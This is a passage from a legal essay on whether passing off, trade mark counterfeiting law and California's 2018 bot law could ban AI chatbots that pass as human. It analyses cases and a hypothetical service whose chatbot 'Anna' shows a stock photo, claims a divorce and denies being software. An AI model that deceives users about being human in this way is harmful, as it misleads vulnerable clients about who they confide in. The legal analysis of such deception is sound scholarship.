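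Arnold (2010), in *Diageo North America, Inc & Anor v Intercontinental Brands (ICB) Ltd*, traces the doctrine through mostly drinks cases, from "Spanish champagne" in 1960 through sherry, whisky and Swiss chocolate. Two points in his account bear on any wider use of the doctrine. First, Lord Diplock said in the advocaat case that a court must be able to define the product "with reasonable precision", and that the larger the class of traders, the harder it is for one of them to show more than minimal damage to his own business. Second, damage can mean more than lost sales. The trial judge saw no real likelihood of serious harm to the champagne houses from Elderflower Champagne, a soft drink that cost £2.45, a third or less of the usual price of champagne. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because each tolerated imitation would make the name less distinctive.

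Arnold's own case was about Vodkat, a clear drink with 22% alcohol, made by mixing vodka with a cheaper fermented alcohol. European rules required at least 37.5% for anything sold as vodka. Diageo, which makes Smirnoff, sued the producer, ICB. ICB argued that only names with prestige, such as champagne, deserve protection. Arnold disagreed because goodwill is whatever attracts customers, whether they admire a product or simply like it.

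More than 13 million bottles had been sold by the time of the trial. Tesco's till receipts listed the drink as vodka, and the Advertising Standards Authority called it vodka in a ruling on complaints about the advertisements. A Diageo director watched a woman in Sainsbury's check the surprisingly low price with an assistant and put a bottle in her trolley. When he told her that it was half-strength, she swapped it for vodka.

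The regulators had meanwhile done little. The trade association for gin and vodka complained repeatedly, and the local trading standards office made ICB reword its labels but never made it change the product's name, apparently because no consumers had complained. The supermarket Iceland, however, had a file of complaints. Three of its customers said the product was deceptive, and another seven had clearly taken it for vodka but complained of something else, such as a "nasty taste". A person who confides in a chatbot and finds the replies oddly cold might likewise complain about the service without suspecting the reason. An authority that waits for people to complain of deception will therefore miss most cases.

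The Greek yoghurt litigation shows how many people a seller has to mislead. Fage, a Greek company, sold over 95% of the yoghurt that British shops called Greek. For about 25 years, the trade had by unwritten convention used "Greek yoghurt" for yoghurt made in Greece and thickened by straining, and "Greek style" for yoghurt made elsewhere, usually with thickeners. In 2012 Chobani began selling American-made yoghurt in Britain as Greek yoghurt, although its advisers had all warned that British buyers would think it came from Greece.

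Briggs (2013), in *Fage UK Ltd & Anor v Chobani UK Ltd & Anor*, held that it was enough for a substantial proportion of the relevant public to share that understanding, rejecting Chobani's argument that all, or nearly all, had to. He found that probably well over half of those who bought Greek yoghurt thought it was made in Greece, and that this mattered to a substantial number of them, though they were a modest share of yoghurt eaters as a whole. Kitchin (2014), in *FAGE UK Limited v Chobani UK Limited*, gave the leading judgment when the Court of Appeal dismissed Chobani's appeal. Some of the best evidence of goodwill was that supermarkets charged more for their own-label Greek yoghurt than for own-label Greek style yoghurt, a difference that Fage's brand could not explain.

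The false belief therefore has to matter to the buyer as well as being common. Under Harari's proposal, by contrast, the pretence is wrong even when the customer would not have cared.

### When a disclaimer fails

The importers of Spanish champagne argued that the word "Spanish" gave buyers all the information they needed. The judge in the later sherry case explained that a buyer who doesn't know where champagne comes from has no reason to read "Spanish" as a warning, and may think he is buying real champagne. The phrase "virtual assistant" has the same defect, because some human secretaries who work remotely use it as their job title.

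ICB argued that it had never called Vodkat vodka, that the label showed 22%, and that the price was low. Arnold answered that many buyers would not notice the percentage, others would not know what it implied, and some would think the drink was a bargain. ICB had also changed the description several times, from "alcoholic vodka blend" through "Imperial Superior" and "Alcoholic Spirit Drink" to "Classic Schnapps Drink". An ordinary buyer could not tell from the early versions what was in the bottle.

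He then said that ICB could probably have kept the name if its whole presentation of the drink had stopped suggesting vodka. That meant putting "a mixture of fermented alcohol and vodka" prominently on the front, avoiding any packaging reminiscent of vodka, telling shops to shelve the drink well away from vodka, and using its advertising to teach the public what it was.

In *Norman v Bennett* (1974), a criminal case under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, Lord Widgery said that a disclaimer can neutralise a false description only if it is "as bold, precise and compelling as the trade description itself" and reaches the buyer just as effectively. The Court of Appeal approved this test in *Regina v Southwood* (1987), where a dealer had falsified a car's odometer and his disclaimer of the mileage did not protect him. A judge later cited *Southwood* when the politician Alan Clark sued Associated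 Newspapers for passing off over a parody diary. Clark won, although the column named its real author.

Under *Norman*, a court compares the correction with the claim, which an inspector could also do from a screenshot or a recording. In passing off, the court asks whether a substantial number of people would still be misled, and answering that may require surveys and witnesses. One of Fage's witnesses, Fiona Prior, read "made in USA" on the back of a free pot of Chobani when she got home, and complained to trading standards. She called herself something of a "label freak", and most shoppers don't pay that much attention to labels.

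For a legislator, the *Norman* rule is the better starting point, because a company can apply it before launch without commissioning a survey. It is also demanding, because a telephone agent with a warm human voice gives the false impression that it is human in every sentence, and one quick disclosure at the start of the call is hardly as compelling. The rule does not settle how often the agent would have to repeat the warning.

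### Supplying the means of deception

In the 1990s two dealers, Conway and Nicholson, registered internet addresses containing famous company names and tried to sell them. One of them offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000 plus tax, and British Telecommunications could have bought bt.org for £4,700. Marks & Spencer, Virgin, Sainsbury's and others sued. The dealers said they had deceived nobody, because they had never used the addresses to trade.

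Sumption partly agreed, saying there was "no such tort as going equipped for passing-off". But he ruled against the dealers because they threatened to cause passing off in the future. Only Marks & Spencer had an honest use for the Marks & Spencer address, and it was worth money to the dealers only because of what someone else might do with it.

The Court of Appeal went further. In the central passage, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *mbna v freeman*, Aldous found that judges can grant an injunction against anyone who has, or intends to supply to another, an "instrument of fraud". A name that will inherently lead to passing off is such an instrument. A more ambiguous name may also be one, depending on its similarity to the other name, the defendant's intention, the type of trade and the surrounding circumstances. SCL's *Staking out a Wider Domain* says brand owners have relied on the case many times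 since. For example, in LCCSA's *Global Projects Management Ltd & Anor v Citigroup Inc & Ors* (2005), merely registering and keeping a misleading address amounted to passing off.

This test resembles the British rules on forgers' equipment, which treat a colour printer differently from a device built for forging notes. A general language model has many honest uses and does not inherently make people think it is human. A package of invented counsellors, with stock photographs, life stories and instructions to deny being software, is much closer to the domain name marksandspencer.com. The test also considers intention, so a seller who advertises an ordinary voice model as a way to fool customers could be liable. The remedy is an injunction, which needs no criminal conviction and is a milder and quicker way to reach suppliers than Dennett's penalties. Using this approach for a ban would require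 a change, because the deception in passing-off cases has to threaten a trader's goodwill.

### Could sellers of human work protect the word "human"?

Suppose a publisher sells machine translations under an invented translator's name, and a group of literary translators sues for passing off. No reported English case seems to involve these facts, so the closest precedents are the cases on food and drink.

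The translators would have to define their class, but the definition need not be statutory. Vodka had a European regulation, while advocaat had a broadly agreed recipe and Greek yoghurt only an unwritten convention. The class can also be broad. Arnold accepted that vodka could come from any country and from grain or potatoes, and that a few irregular flavoured versions did not blur the class. Translators who revise a machine's draft are a harder problem, because there are many of them. A judge is unlikely to decide whether their work is human translation if the trade itself cannot.

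They would also need to show that the description attracts customers. Laddie, the trial judge in the Swiss chocolate case, gave "French ball-bearings" as a phrase that only tells buyers where something comes from. If readers pay extra for human translation, as shoppers did for Greek yoghurt, that would be strong evidence. The word "human" is awkward for claimants because until recently nobody had a reason to use it. Nobody advertised a novel as human-written when every novel was, just as Greeks call their yoghurt strained rather than Greek. The goodwill probably lies in older words that used to imply a person, such as "translator", "author" or "counsellor", and claimants might do better to defend those.

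If the rest of the claim succeeded, the publisher could not defend itself by showing that its translations were just as good. Laddie thought that champagne houses could still sue if others made an indistinguishable wine, and Scotch distillers if foreign rivals matched their whisky, because it is enough that the public believes the product is special. Extended passing off therefore gives no weight to the most common defence of AI services, that the customer got something equally good.

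Delay could defeat a claim by translators. The Spanish sherry producers proved that "sherry" alone meant wine from Jerez, but they had let others sell "British sherry" for so long that the court refused to stop it. If companies call their machine services translators or counsellors for a decade without challenge, they may acquire a right to the words. A claim on behalf of all human workers would also be difficult because the class includes anyone who sells their own work. On Lord Diplock's reasoning, an individual member of such a large class could hardly show that one deceptive bot had damaged his business. Smaller groups, such as accredited therapists or literary translators, would have a better chance.

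Certification marks avoid some of these problems. The owner sets a standard, lets traders who meet it display the mark, and can sue those who display it without permission. The owner cannot itself trade in the goods or services it certifies. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, began letting authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books. The Guild's rules can define the term, including how much software help is acceptable. Like the EURion circles on banknotes, the mark identifies the genuine article, so readers cannot tell from its absence whether a person wrote the book. A publisher who invents a translator but never uses the logo does not infringe the mark. The mark also depends on authors telling the truth, since an examiner cannot tell from the finished text who or what wrote it.

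### Why the celebrity cases do not help

Passing off already protects some people whose faces or voices appear in advertising. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won in 2002 against Talksport, a radio station that had altered a photograph to suggest that he endorsed it. Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, won in 2015 against Topshop over a T-shirt with her picture on it. Her earlier work with Topshop mattered because it made shoppers more likely to assume she had approved the shirt. *Deepfakes and digital replicas* (Osborne, 2026) stresses that the wrong in both cases was the false impression of endorsement, not the use of the image itself. The Court of Appeal said in Rihanna's case that English law has no general image right.

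How well passing off protects people depends on their commercial fame. Fairhurst (2025), in *Common law*, expects it to work against a synthetic version of someone known for endorsements, but rates the protection as low for lesser-known people and for politicians, who do not sell their image. Private individuals usually have no goodwill to damage. Bosher (2026), in *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, therefore proposes an automatic right in one's own personality that lasts until 70 years after death. The British government had promised to consult on image rights in summer 2026.

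Even Bosher's right would belong to the person copied. An invented Anna copies no real person, so nobody could sue on her behalf, and "humanity" is not a trader with a reputation for endorsing products.

### A counselling service whose "Anna" is a machine

A hypothetical company sells counselling by text message for £30 a week. The counsellor is a language model, but the website shows a smiling woman and the words "Anna, your counsellor", and Anna tells clients that she went through a divorce herself. The terms and conditions say that the company "may use automated tools to support delivery". A practice that employs forty human counsellors and has offered the same kind of service for ten years wants to stop the company.

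The practice has no ordinary passing-off claim, because nobody thinks that Anna works there. It has to argue that "counsellor" denotes a class of service whose providers share goodwill. British law doesn't restrict the title, so there is no official definition like the one for vodka, but professional registers and long usage might establish its meaning. The court would ask what the word meant when Anna's company launched, because it assesses goodwill at that date. If people then paid £60 for a counsellor and £10 for a wellbeing app, the practice could cite the difference as evidence, but it would have to show that they paid more for a person and not for training or longer sessions.

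A survey could help if its questions were clear. Chobani's survey began by handing people a pot and asking "Do you eat products like this?", which could have meant any yoghurt or only the thick kind. Briggs found it very hard to work out whom the answers represented. The practice should show people Anna's website and ask who or what they think would be replying to them, then ask whether that matters to them.

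Misrepresentation is the easiest element to prove. The photograph, the title and the divorce all suggest a real woman, and the company's motives are irrelevant to liability. To gather evidence, the practice could have its solicitors pose as clients, which one judge called an "odious necessity". Courts accept such evidence if the approach is fair and the defendant gets a proper chance to investigate it. The saved messages would settle most arguments about what was said, which a shop assistant's memory could not.

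The line about automated tools would not protect the company under *Norman*, because it is less bold than the photograph, less precise than "counsellor", and far less compelling than a story about a divorce. Arnold's four steps apply fairly directly to this case. The company should say "AI program" beside the name wherever it appears, drop the photograph and the life story, ask app stores and directories not to list Anna among counsellors, and advertise the service as software. It could then probably keep the name Anna.

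Damage is less certain. The practice might prove that clients left for Anna, and that more services like it would make "counsellor" mean anything that replies sympathetically. With forty staff, the practice has a chance of succeeding. Lord Diplock's warning about large classes would apply to a counsellor who works alone with a dozen clients. If the claim succeeds, the practice gets an injunction and can recover either its losses or the company's profits. It might also get an injunction against a software house that sold the Anna persona ready-made, on the basis that the persona is an instrument of fraud.

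The client who told Anna about her marriage gets nothing from this lawsuit, because passing off protects property in goodwill and she has none. Her own claim would be for misrepresentation in contract. As Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead*, this requires a false statement by the other party or its agent that induced her to make the contract. The website's phrase "your counsellor" probably qualifies. The divorce story may not, because Anna told it after the client had paid, unless it persuaded the client to renew. Young points out that the traditional rules assume human intention and agency, which makes a chatbot's statements harder to fit under them. In January 2026 an expert group, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, began consulting on how English law should treat harm caused by AI. The client also has to find out that Anna is a machine before she can claim anything.

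If a campaign group funded the service and offered it free to influence its users, she would probably have no contract to rely on. Lord Diplock's definition of passing off also covers only misrepresentations "made by a trader in the course of trade". The practice can sue only while it survives, so once machines have driven human counsellors out of business, nobody with goodwill in human counselling will be left to sue.

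## Trade mark counterfeiting: likely confusion and the duties of marketplaces

A trader who sues for passing off has to prove each time that customers know its name or packaging. The owner of a registered trade mark avoids most of that work, because the register records the mark and the goods it covers. Registration also makes it easier to treat fakes as a crime, since an investigator can compare a suspect label with the registered mark. Trade mark law therefore combines criminal penalties, like those for forging banknotes, with a test of what the public is likely to believe.

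### What makes a mark counterfeit

The Lanham Act, the main American trade mark statute (Title 15 of the U.S. Code), defines two kinds of fake mark. A counterfeit is a spurious mark "identical with, or substantially indistinguishable from, a registered mark". A "colorable imitation" is any mark that resembles a registered one so closely that it is likely to confuse people. A brand owner can sue over either, but only sellers of counterfeits can face prison.

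The U.S. Code's *Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services* makes it a crime to deal intentionally in goods or services while knowingly using a counterfeit mark on them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Trademark Counterfeiting*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the mark was counterfeit, but not that he knew the genuine mark was registered. A trader who honestly believes his handbags are genuine has not committed this crime, though the brand owner can still sue him.

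The crime is narrow in other ways. The owner must be using the genuine mark, and the fake must appear on the kind of goods for which the owner registered it. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, if a mark is registered only for typewriters, an identical mark on typewriter paper is not a counterfeit. The fake must also be likely to confuse. Sparkman and Berman (2023) consider the courts' analysis of counterfeiting less developed than their analysis of ordinary infringement, and argue that a mark can be counterfeit even if the products that carry it look different.

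A first offence carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $2 million, or $5 million for a company. The maximum rises to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death. Trafficking includes possessing counterfeit goods with intent to sell them and, since 2006, dealing in fake labels and packaging on their own. Prosecutions are rare, as they are for banknote counterfeiting. TRAC counted 54 prosecutions and 18 convictions in fiscal year 2026, up to March.

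A ban on AI impersonation could borrow this mental element. The prosecutor would have to prove that an operator knew people were taking its software for a person, but not that it intended to defraud them or had read the disclosure rules. That would catch a company that told its chatbot Anna to deny being a machine, and also one that gave no such instruction but learned from the transcripts that customers thought the chatbot was human and carried on. Selling ready-made human personas would be the counterpart of the offence of dealing in labels, and an English judge might already call such personas instruments of fraud.

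### How American courts judge confusion

In a civil case, the court asks whether a substantial number of ordinarily careful buyers would probably be mistaken about where the goods come from or whether the two businesses are connected. Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for deciding this. The best known is the Second Circuit's list of eight, from *Polaroid v. Polarad* (1961). Judges weigh the factors together and do not simply count them.

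| *Polaroid* factor | Possible counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Strength of the claimant's mark | How strongly the setting implies a person, as the title "counsellor" does |
| Similarity of the two marks | How closely the name, voice and manner resemble a person's |
| Closeness of the two products | Whether people normally do this job |
| Chance that the claimant will enter the defendant's market | None |
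| Actual confusion | Conversations in which users treat the bot as a person |
| Defendant's good faith | Whether instructions include a life story or a denial |
| Quality of the defendant's product | None, although better replies probably mislead more people |
| Sophistication of the buyers | Whether users are children, ill or in a hurry |

The two factors without a counterpart concern rivalry between businesses. Evidence of actual confusion is usually scarce in trade mark cases, because confused shoppers seldom discover their mistake. It should be plentiful with chatbots, because their operators often keep every conversation. A user who asks Anna how her children are, for example, has left a clear record that he believes Anna is human. Users' sophistication may matter less than lawyers expect, since experience with chatbots did not reliably help Jones and Bergen's interrogators identify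 them.

Weighing factors suits a civil court that is deciding whether to stop a product. It helps a company much less before launch, and it would make a poor definition of a crime, because two reasonable judges can weigh the same factors differently.

### Surveys with a control group

Trade mark lawyers often measure confusion by survey. In the Eveready format, named after 1970s litigation over the battery brand, interviewers show people the disputed product and ask who makes it, why they think so, and what else that company makes.

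Some people name the famous brand whatever they see, because they are guessing or know no other. Researchers therefore show a control group a product that is as similar as possible but lacks the disputed feature. Net confusion is the rate of confusion among people shown the disputed product minus the rate in the control group. Courts have no fixed threshold, but a net figure above 25% usually helps the claimant and one below 10% usually helps the defendant.

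A survey of Anna's counselling service would recruit adults who might pay for counselling by text. Half would use the service as customers do, with the photograph, the title and the story about a divorce. The other half, the control group, would chat with the same model, but with "AI program" beside its name and without the photograph or the story. After ten minutes, interviewers would ask everyone "Who or what do you think was replying to you?" and "Why do you say that?" The questions are open-ended because offering a choice between "a human" and "a computer" would raise a doubt that real customers may not have.

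If 50% of the first group and 15% of the control group said a person had replied, net confusion would be 35%. Some confusion in the control group is likely, since even ELIZA sometimes passed as human.

The choice of control largely decides the result. If the company's expert kept the photograph and the life story in the control version and added only a small notice that nobody reads, both groups would be equally deceived, net confusion would be close to zero, and the company would present this as proof of innocence. If the complaint is about a natural-sounding voice, the control has to sound artificial. Somebody must decide which features are objectionable before anyone can run the survey, and a statute could do that better than two opposing experts.

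A survey also tests only one version of a system. A juice carton stays the same during a lawsuit, but a company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, so a survey from March may be weak evidence about the chatbot in June.

### Confusion among people who bought nothing

Someone who buys a very cheap Rolex at a flea market usually knows that it is fake. In *United States v. Torkington* (1987), the Eleventh Circuit held that the buyer's knowledge was no defense for the seller, because the counterfeiting statute also covers the confusion of people who see the watch later, known as post-sale confusion.

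The main British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL (Respondent) v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025). Iconix owns the Umbro sportswear brand, whose logos have appeared on football boots in Britain since 1987. Dream Pairs began selling footwear with its own logo through Amazon and eBay in 2018. The trial judge found only a faint resemblance between the logos and no likelihood of confusion. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found the similarity moderately high because a person standing near someone wearing the boots sees the logo from above and at an angle.

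The Supreme Court accepted much of Iconix's legal argument. Judges may consider how people realistically see a logo after the sale. For a boot, that means from head height on someone else's foot. The average consumer whose impression counts need not have bought the product, and the confusion need not affect a later purchase. But there must be more than one logo reminding people of the other. Dream Pairs still won, because an appeal court may replace a trial judge's assessment only if it finds an identifiable flaw, such as a gap in logic, and the Supreme Court found none.

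The same pattern occurs when someone has an AI agent phone a restaurant in a human voice, as users of OpenClaw could. The user knows that the agent is software, and the vendor may have told her so on every screen of the app, but the restaurant manager, the only person likely to be deceived, has been told nothing. The vendor would still comply with a disclosure law that protects only its customers. The same is true when a man lets a bot write to his matches on a dating site.

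A drafter who followed *Iconix* would protect anyone the system communicates with and judge the call as the manager hears it, over a noisy line in the middle of service. The manager would not have to show that he lost a booking, but he would need to have believed that a person was calling, not just been reminded of one by the voice.

Trade mark law gives less guidance on who should be liable. The seller of counterfeit boots is liable but the wearer is not, because wearing them is not a use in the course of trade. The user of a voice agent plays a larger part than the wearer, since she may have told it to say it was her assistant Tom. It therefore makes sense to require the vendor to make the agent tell the person it calls that it is an AI, and to hold the user responsible if she removes this disclosure or tells the agent to lie.

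### When a marketplace answers for its sellers

American trade mark law also reaches businesses that help others to infringe. In the leading case, *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), generic drug makers sold capsules in the same colours as a branded drug, and some pharmacists dispensed the generics under the brand name. The Supreme Court said that a supplier is liable if it intentionally induces another to infringe, or continues to supply someone "it knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

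*Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications* (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, 2026) traces both branches of the test to older drinks and medicine cases. In 1924, the Court held a drug company responsible because its salesman had encouraged druggists to substitute its Quin-Coco for a rival's Coco-Quinine. In 1946, a judge refused to hold a cola maker liable for bars that served its drink to customers who had ordered Coca-Cola. He said a supplier doesn't have to refuse every buyer who might cheat, but it may be liable if it knows that a buyer will cheat or can reasonably be expected to.

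Courts have since disagreed about how much a marketplace must know. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller showed that eBay knew many of the Tiffany goods on its site were fake. The Second Circuit held that this general knowledge was not enough for liability, and that eBay had to act only when it knew about particular listings or sellers. eBay had promptly removed the listings that Tiffany reported, so it was not liable for them.

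Other courts have been stricter with owners of physical premises, holding flea markets and commercial landlords liable for knowing that counterfeiting was widespread and doing nothing. In a case about fake Luxottica eyewear, the Eleventh Circuit thought a jury could reasonably expect the landlord of a mall to take a quick look at its 130 booths.

Even under *Tiffany*, a marketplace cannot escape liability by deliberately avoiding knowledge of counterfeits, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, sets out the test that the Supreme Court adopted for patents in 2011. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. A platform that switched off its bot detector because it kept finding bots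 would probably meet this test, while one that never built a detector probably would not.

### Whether *Cox v. Sony* has narrowed the rule

Cox, an American internet provider, received over 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers sharing music illegally. It disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement, and hundreds of thousands of customers for not paying their bills. A jury awarded record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that verdict.

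Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant can prove that intent by showing either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that a particular customer infringes is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting.

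The decision did not mention *Inwood*, which remains the law for trade marks. In July 2026, a federal judge in Washington dismissed a trade mark claim against a commercial landlord in *Pepaj v. Barcode* and said she or he did not need to decide whether *Cox* applied. No later decision seems to have settled whether it does.

Bernstein and colleagues nonetheless expect *Cox* to influence trade mark cases. Judges developed secondary liability for copyright and trade mark infringement from the same common law, and policing users is as burdensome for a marketplace in one field as in the other. In 1984 the Supreme Court said the trade mark test was the narrower of the two, but after *Cox* it is much the wider. If courts bring the two into line, the flea-market and landlord cases look the most vulnerable. Wilful blindness would also matter less, because it is a substitute for knowledge, and knowledge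 would no longer be enough for liability.

These are good reasons for the Supreme Court to revisit *Inwood*, but lower courts have to follow it until it does. The reasoning in *Cox* is also open to attack. Ochoa points out that Sony had no further contact with buyers of the video recorders at issue in the 1984 case, while an internet provider has a continuing relationship with each subscriber and can end it. Sprigman (2026), in *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony*, faults the Court for mishandling intent and treating very different kinds of intermediary alike.

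### Model providers, voice vendors and platforms

Secondary liability applies only if the user has broken some other rule, so a provider cannot be secondarily liable unless a ban makes it unlawful for the deployer to let a bot pass as human. After *Cox*, an American legislature should also write the provider's duty into the ban. Justice Thomas remarked that "when Congress intends to impose secondary liability, it does so expressly", and a court may infer from a statute's silence that the legislature meant to exclude suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission once proposed a regulation that would cover suppliers.

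Ochoa's distinction between a product and a service can be applied to model providers. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download resembles the maker of a video recorder, because it cannot take the model back. A company that runs the model on its own servers can close a customer's account. Under *Inwood*, it would have to close the account once it knew that the customer was passing the model off as human counsellors. Under *Cox*, it could keep serving the customer, provided that it had not encouraged the deception. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that *Cox* will make AI companies harder to sue over what their users do. Lower courts have already applied the ruling in copyright cases involving NVIDIA and X, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*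 (2026).

Sellers of voice agents are more exposed, because many of them advertise how human their product sounds. In *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that encouragement may be implicit, but must be affirmative and clear to its audience. Under that standard, "your customers will never know" would probably count as encouragement, while "natural conversation" would not. In a trade mark case about fake Gucci goods, the judge similarly allowed a claim of inducement against a company that had advertised card-processing services to "high risk" merchants and helped the counterfeiter set up its payments, but not against a processor that had only handled payments.

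For social platforms, the rule in *Tiffany* is a milder alternative to Harari's threat of jail. Every large platform knows that it has bots posing as people. That general knowledge would not make it liable, but ignoring a well-supported report about a particular account would. The danger in Harari's version was that platforms would check everybody's identity. The *Tiffany* rule gives them less reason to do so, but it also leaves most bots alone until someone reports them.

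### Nobody owns the word "human"

eBay could rely on Tiffany to say which listings were fake. Tiffany knew its own jewellery, had money at stake and could employ people to search the site. No company owns a registered mark for being human, so no company has a reason to do this for bots. A publisher who copied a registered "human made" certification mark onto machine-written books might be using a counterfeit mark, but a chatbot that simply says "I'm a person" uses no mark at all.

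Users who suspect an account would be best placed to send notices, but they will often be wrong, as the judges in *Human or Machine?* were. A platform that suspended every account reported as a bot would silence many real people, some of them reported by opponents who knew they were human. A shop accused of selling fake rings can produce an invoice from Tiffany, but most people have no comparable document to prove that they are human, and asking for a passport brings back the identity checks.

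A drafter could give a regulator the job of sending binding notices, with the power to demand the operator's records before deciding. Each notice would need to identify the account and give evidence other than the account's writing style, such as an admission by the operator or the same messages arriving from hundreds of accounts at once. Reports from the public would then start an inquiry but would not by themselves oblige the platform to remove anyone.

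## California's 2018 bot law: a ban that depends on intent

In September 2018, Governor Jerry Brown of California signed the first American law against undisclosed bots. Legislators had planned to make large platforms act on the public's reports about bots, but they dropped that requirement while drafting the law. The law forbids a much narrower kind of deception than the one Dennett and Harari object to, and liability depends on what the bot's operator intended.

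The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), an analysis for senators, quotes a New York Times investigation that called fake social media accounts "counterfeit coins". The newspaper had found that a company called Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and sold them many times over as followers to celebrities, businesses and politicians. The senators were therefore worried mainly about crowds of fake supporters, which is partly why the law fits today's chatbots badly.

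### The five elements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) added sections 17940 to 17943 to the state's Business and Professions Code. The ban is in section 17941, and a prosecutor would have to prove five things:

1. The defendant used a bot, meaning an online account that is wholly or almost wholly automated.
2. The bot communicated or interacted online with someone in California.
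3. The defendant intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. The defendant did this in order to deceive the person, knowingly, about the content of the communication.
5. The aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator is not liable if it discloses that the account is a bot and the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

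The law defines a bot by how automated the account is, not by whether it seems human, so it covers accounts that nobody would mistake for a person and leaves out fakes run mostly by people. Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, opposed the final bill largely because it left out these fakes, believing that most fraudulent accounts were only partly automated, with one worker perhaps running a hundred of them full-time. In *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (ABTL, 2019), litigator Richard Schwartz suggested that a customer-service account might also fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after the first few questions.

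The law also seems not to cover telephone calls, because a bot has to be an online account, and "online" means on a public-facing website or application. Claire, the bank's voice agent, would probably not be covered for that reason alone.

The fourth element is odd because it requires a lie about what the bot says as well as about what it is. Suppose the counselling company in the passing-off example sold Anna's services to Californians through an app. The photograph and the story about a divorce are good evidence that the company wanted clients to think Anna was human. But if the advice was sound and the company stated the price honestly, it could argue that it hadn't deceived anyone about the content of its messages. A prosecutor could reply that the divorce story is itself false content, but could not make that reply if Anna had only a name and a photograph.

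The California law is closer to the American rule on forged money, which requires intent to defraud, than to the British one. A bot that poses as a person but makes truthful arguments about an election may well be lawful. As with forged money, though, the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anybody was fooled.

The law firm Cooley thinks intent to impersonate may be easy to prove, because it may be enough that a company deliberately used a bot that people could reasonably mistake for a human and did not disclose it. That would satisfy the third element but not the fourth. Cooley reads the fifth element broadly, so it could cover a customer-service bot that gently encourages people to renew a subscription, or posts about immigration that never mention a candidate. However, *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, identifies a gap for bots that lure people to pages full of advertisements,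 because these bots make money from clicks without selling those people anything.

Liability falls on whoever uses the bot. The company that built the model is not liable unless it also uses the bot itself.

The disclosure rule is lenient by the standard of *Norman v Bennett*, which required a correction to be as compelling as the false impression. Schwartz expects that putting the word "bot" in an account's name or biography would probably be enough. The law does not require a bot to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is human, so an operator who labelled the profile could argue that the label is still sufficient if the bot later claims to be human. A court might decide that a label the bot contradicts was not reasonably designed to inform anyone, but the law does not say so explicitly.

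### What the ten-million figure limits

Published summaries disagree about which websites the law covers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote that the law targets platforms with ten million or more monthly visitors from the United States. Schwartz told fellow lawyers much the same and concluded that the law left bots on retail websites unaffected.

The ban applies to bots on any public-facing website or application, whatever its size, including a small dating site or a counselling company's own website. Section 17941 covers bots that are "online", and the definition of that word has no size threshold. The ten-million figure is part of section 17940's definition of "online platform", a term that the ban never uses. That term appears only in section 17942(c), under which the law imposes no duty on the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts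 and internet providers.

The mistake probably comes from the bill's history. In June 2018 the bill defined a bot as an account "on an online platform", and a platform could be any size. In one amendment on 24 August, the California Legislature added the ten-million figure to the definition of a platform and removed the words "on an online platform" from the definition of a bot. If it had made only the first change, EFF would have been right. EFF had worked on the bill with its author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, so a defendant with a small website might cite EFF's account as evidence of what the drafters meant, but a court would start with the text. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) still quotes the June definition of a bot as if it were the law.

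### What the drafters removed

The draft of March 2018 was much closer to the ban that Harari wants. It covered bots on any subject if the operator meant to mislead people and did not disclose the bot. It defined a bot as software that mimics a person so well that a reasonable person cannot tell the difference. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots, decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove each one, and send regular reports to the state's Attorney General.

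In April the Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Hertzberg had agreed to several changes, including a presumption that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it intended to mislead. This would have removed most of the difficulty of proving intent, because an operator who didn't disclose would have had to explain why. By late May this had been replaced by a presumption that operators who disclosed were innocent, and failing to disclose no longer created a presumption of intent.

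In June the California Legislature amended the bill to remove the presumption, the 72-hour duty and the reports to the Attorney General. The amendment also removed detailed disclosure rules, which would have required larger or contrasting type in text, a spoken statement at the start of audio, and at least four seconds on screen in video. An inspector could have checked compliance with those rules from a recording. The same amendment added the requirement of deception about content and limited the ban to sales and votes.

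EFF had campaigned against the 72-hour duty. It argued that platforms can only guess whether an account is a bot, using clues such as its internet address, mouse movements and the timing of keystrokes. These clues can mislead, because people who use privacy software or dictate their posts may look automated. A platform short of time would have satisfied the law by deleting any reported account, and trolls would have learned to report their opponents. Real people might have had to prove their identity to get their accounts back. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, also opposed the bill.

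These are good objections to making platforms judge anonymous reports by a deadline. They are weaker against a duty that begins only after a regulator has investigated and sent evidence. Instead of trying that version, the drafters removed the platforms' duty altogether.

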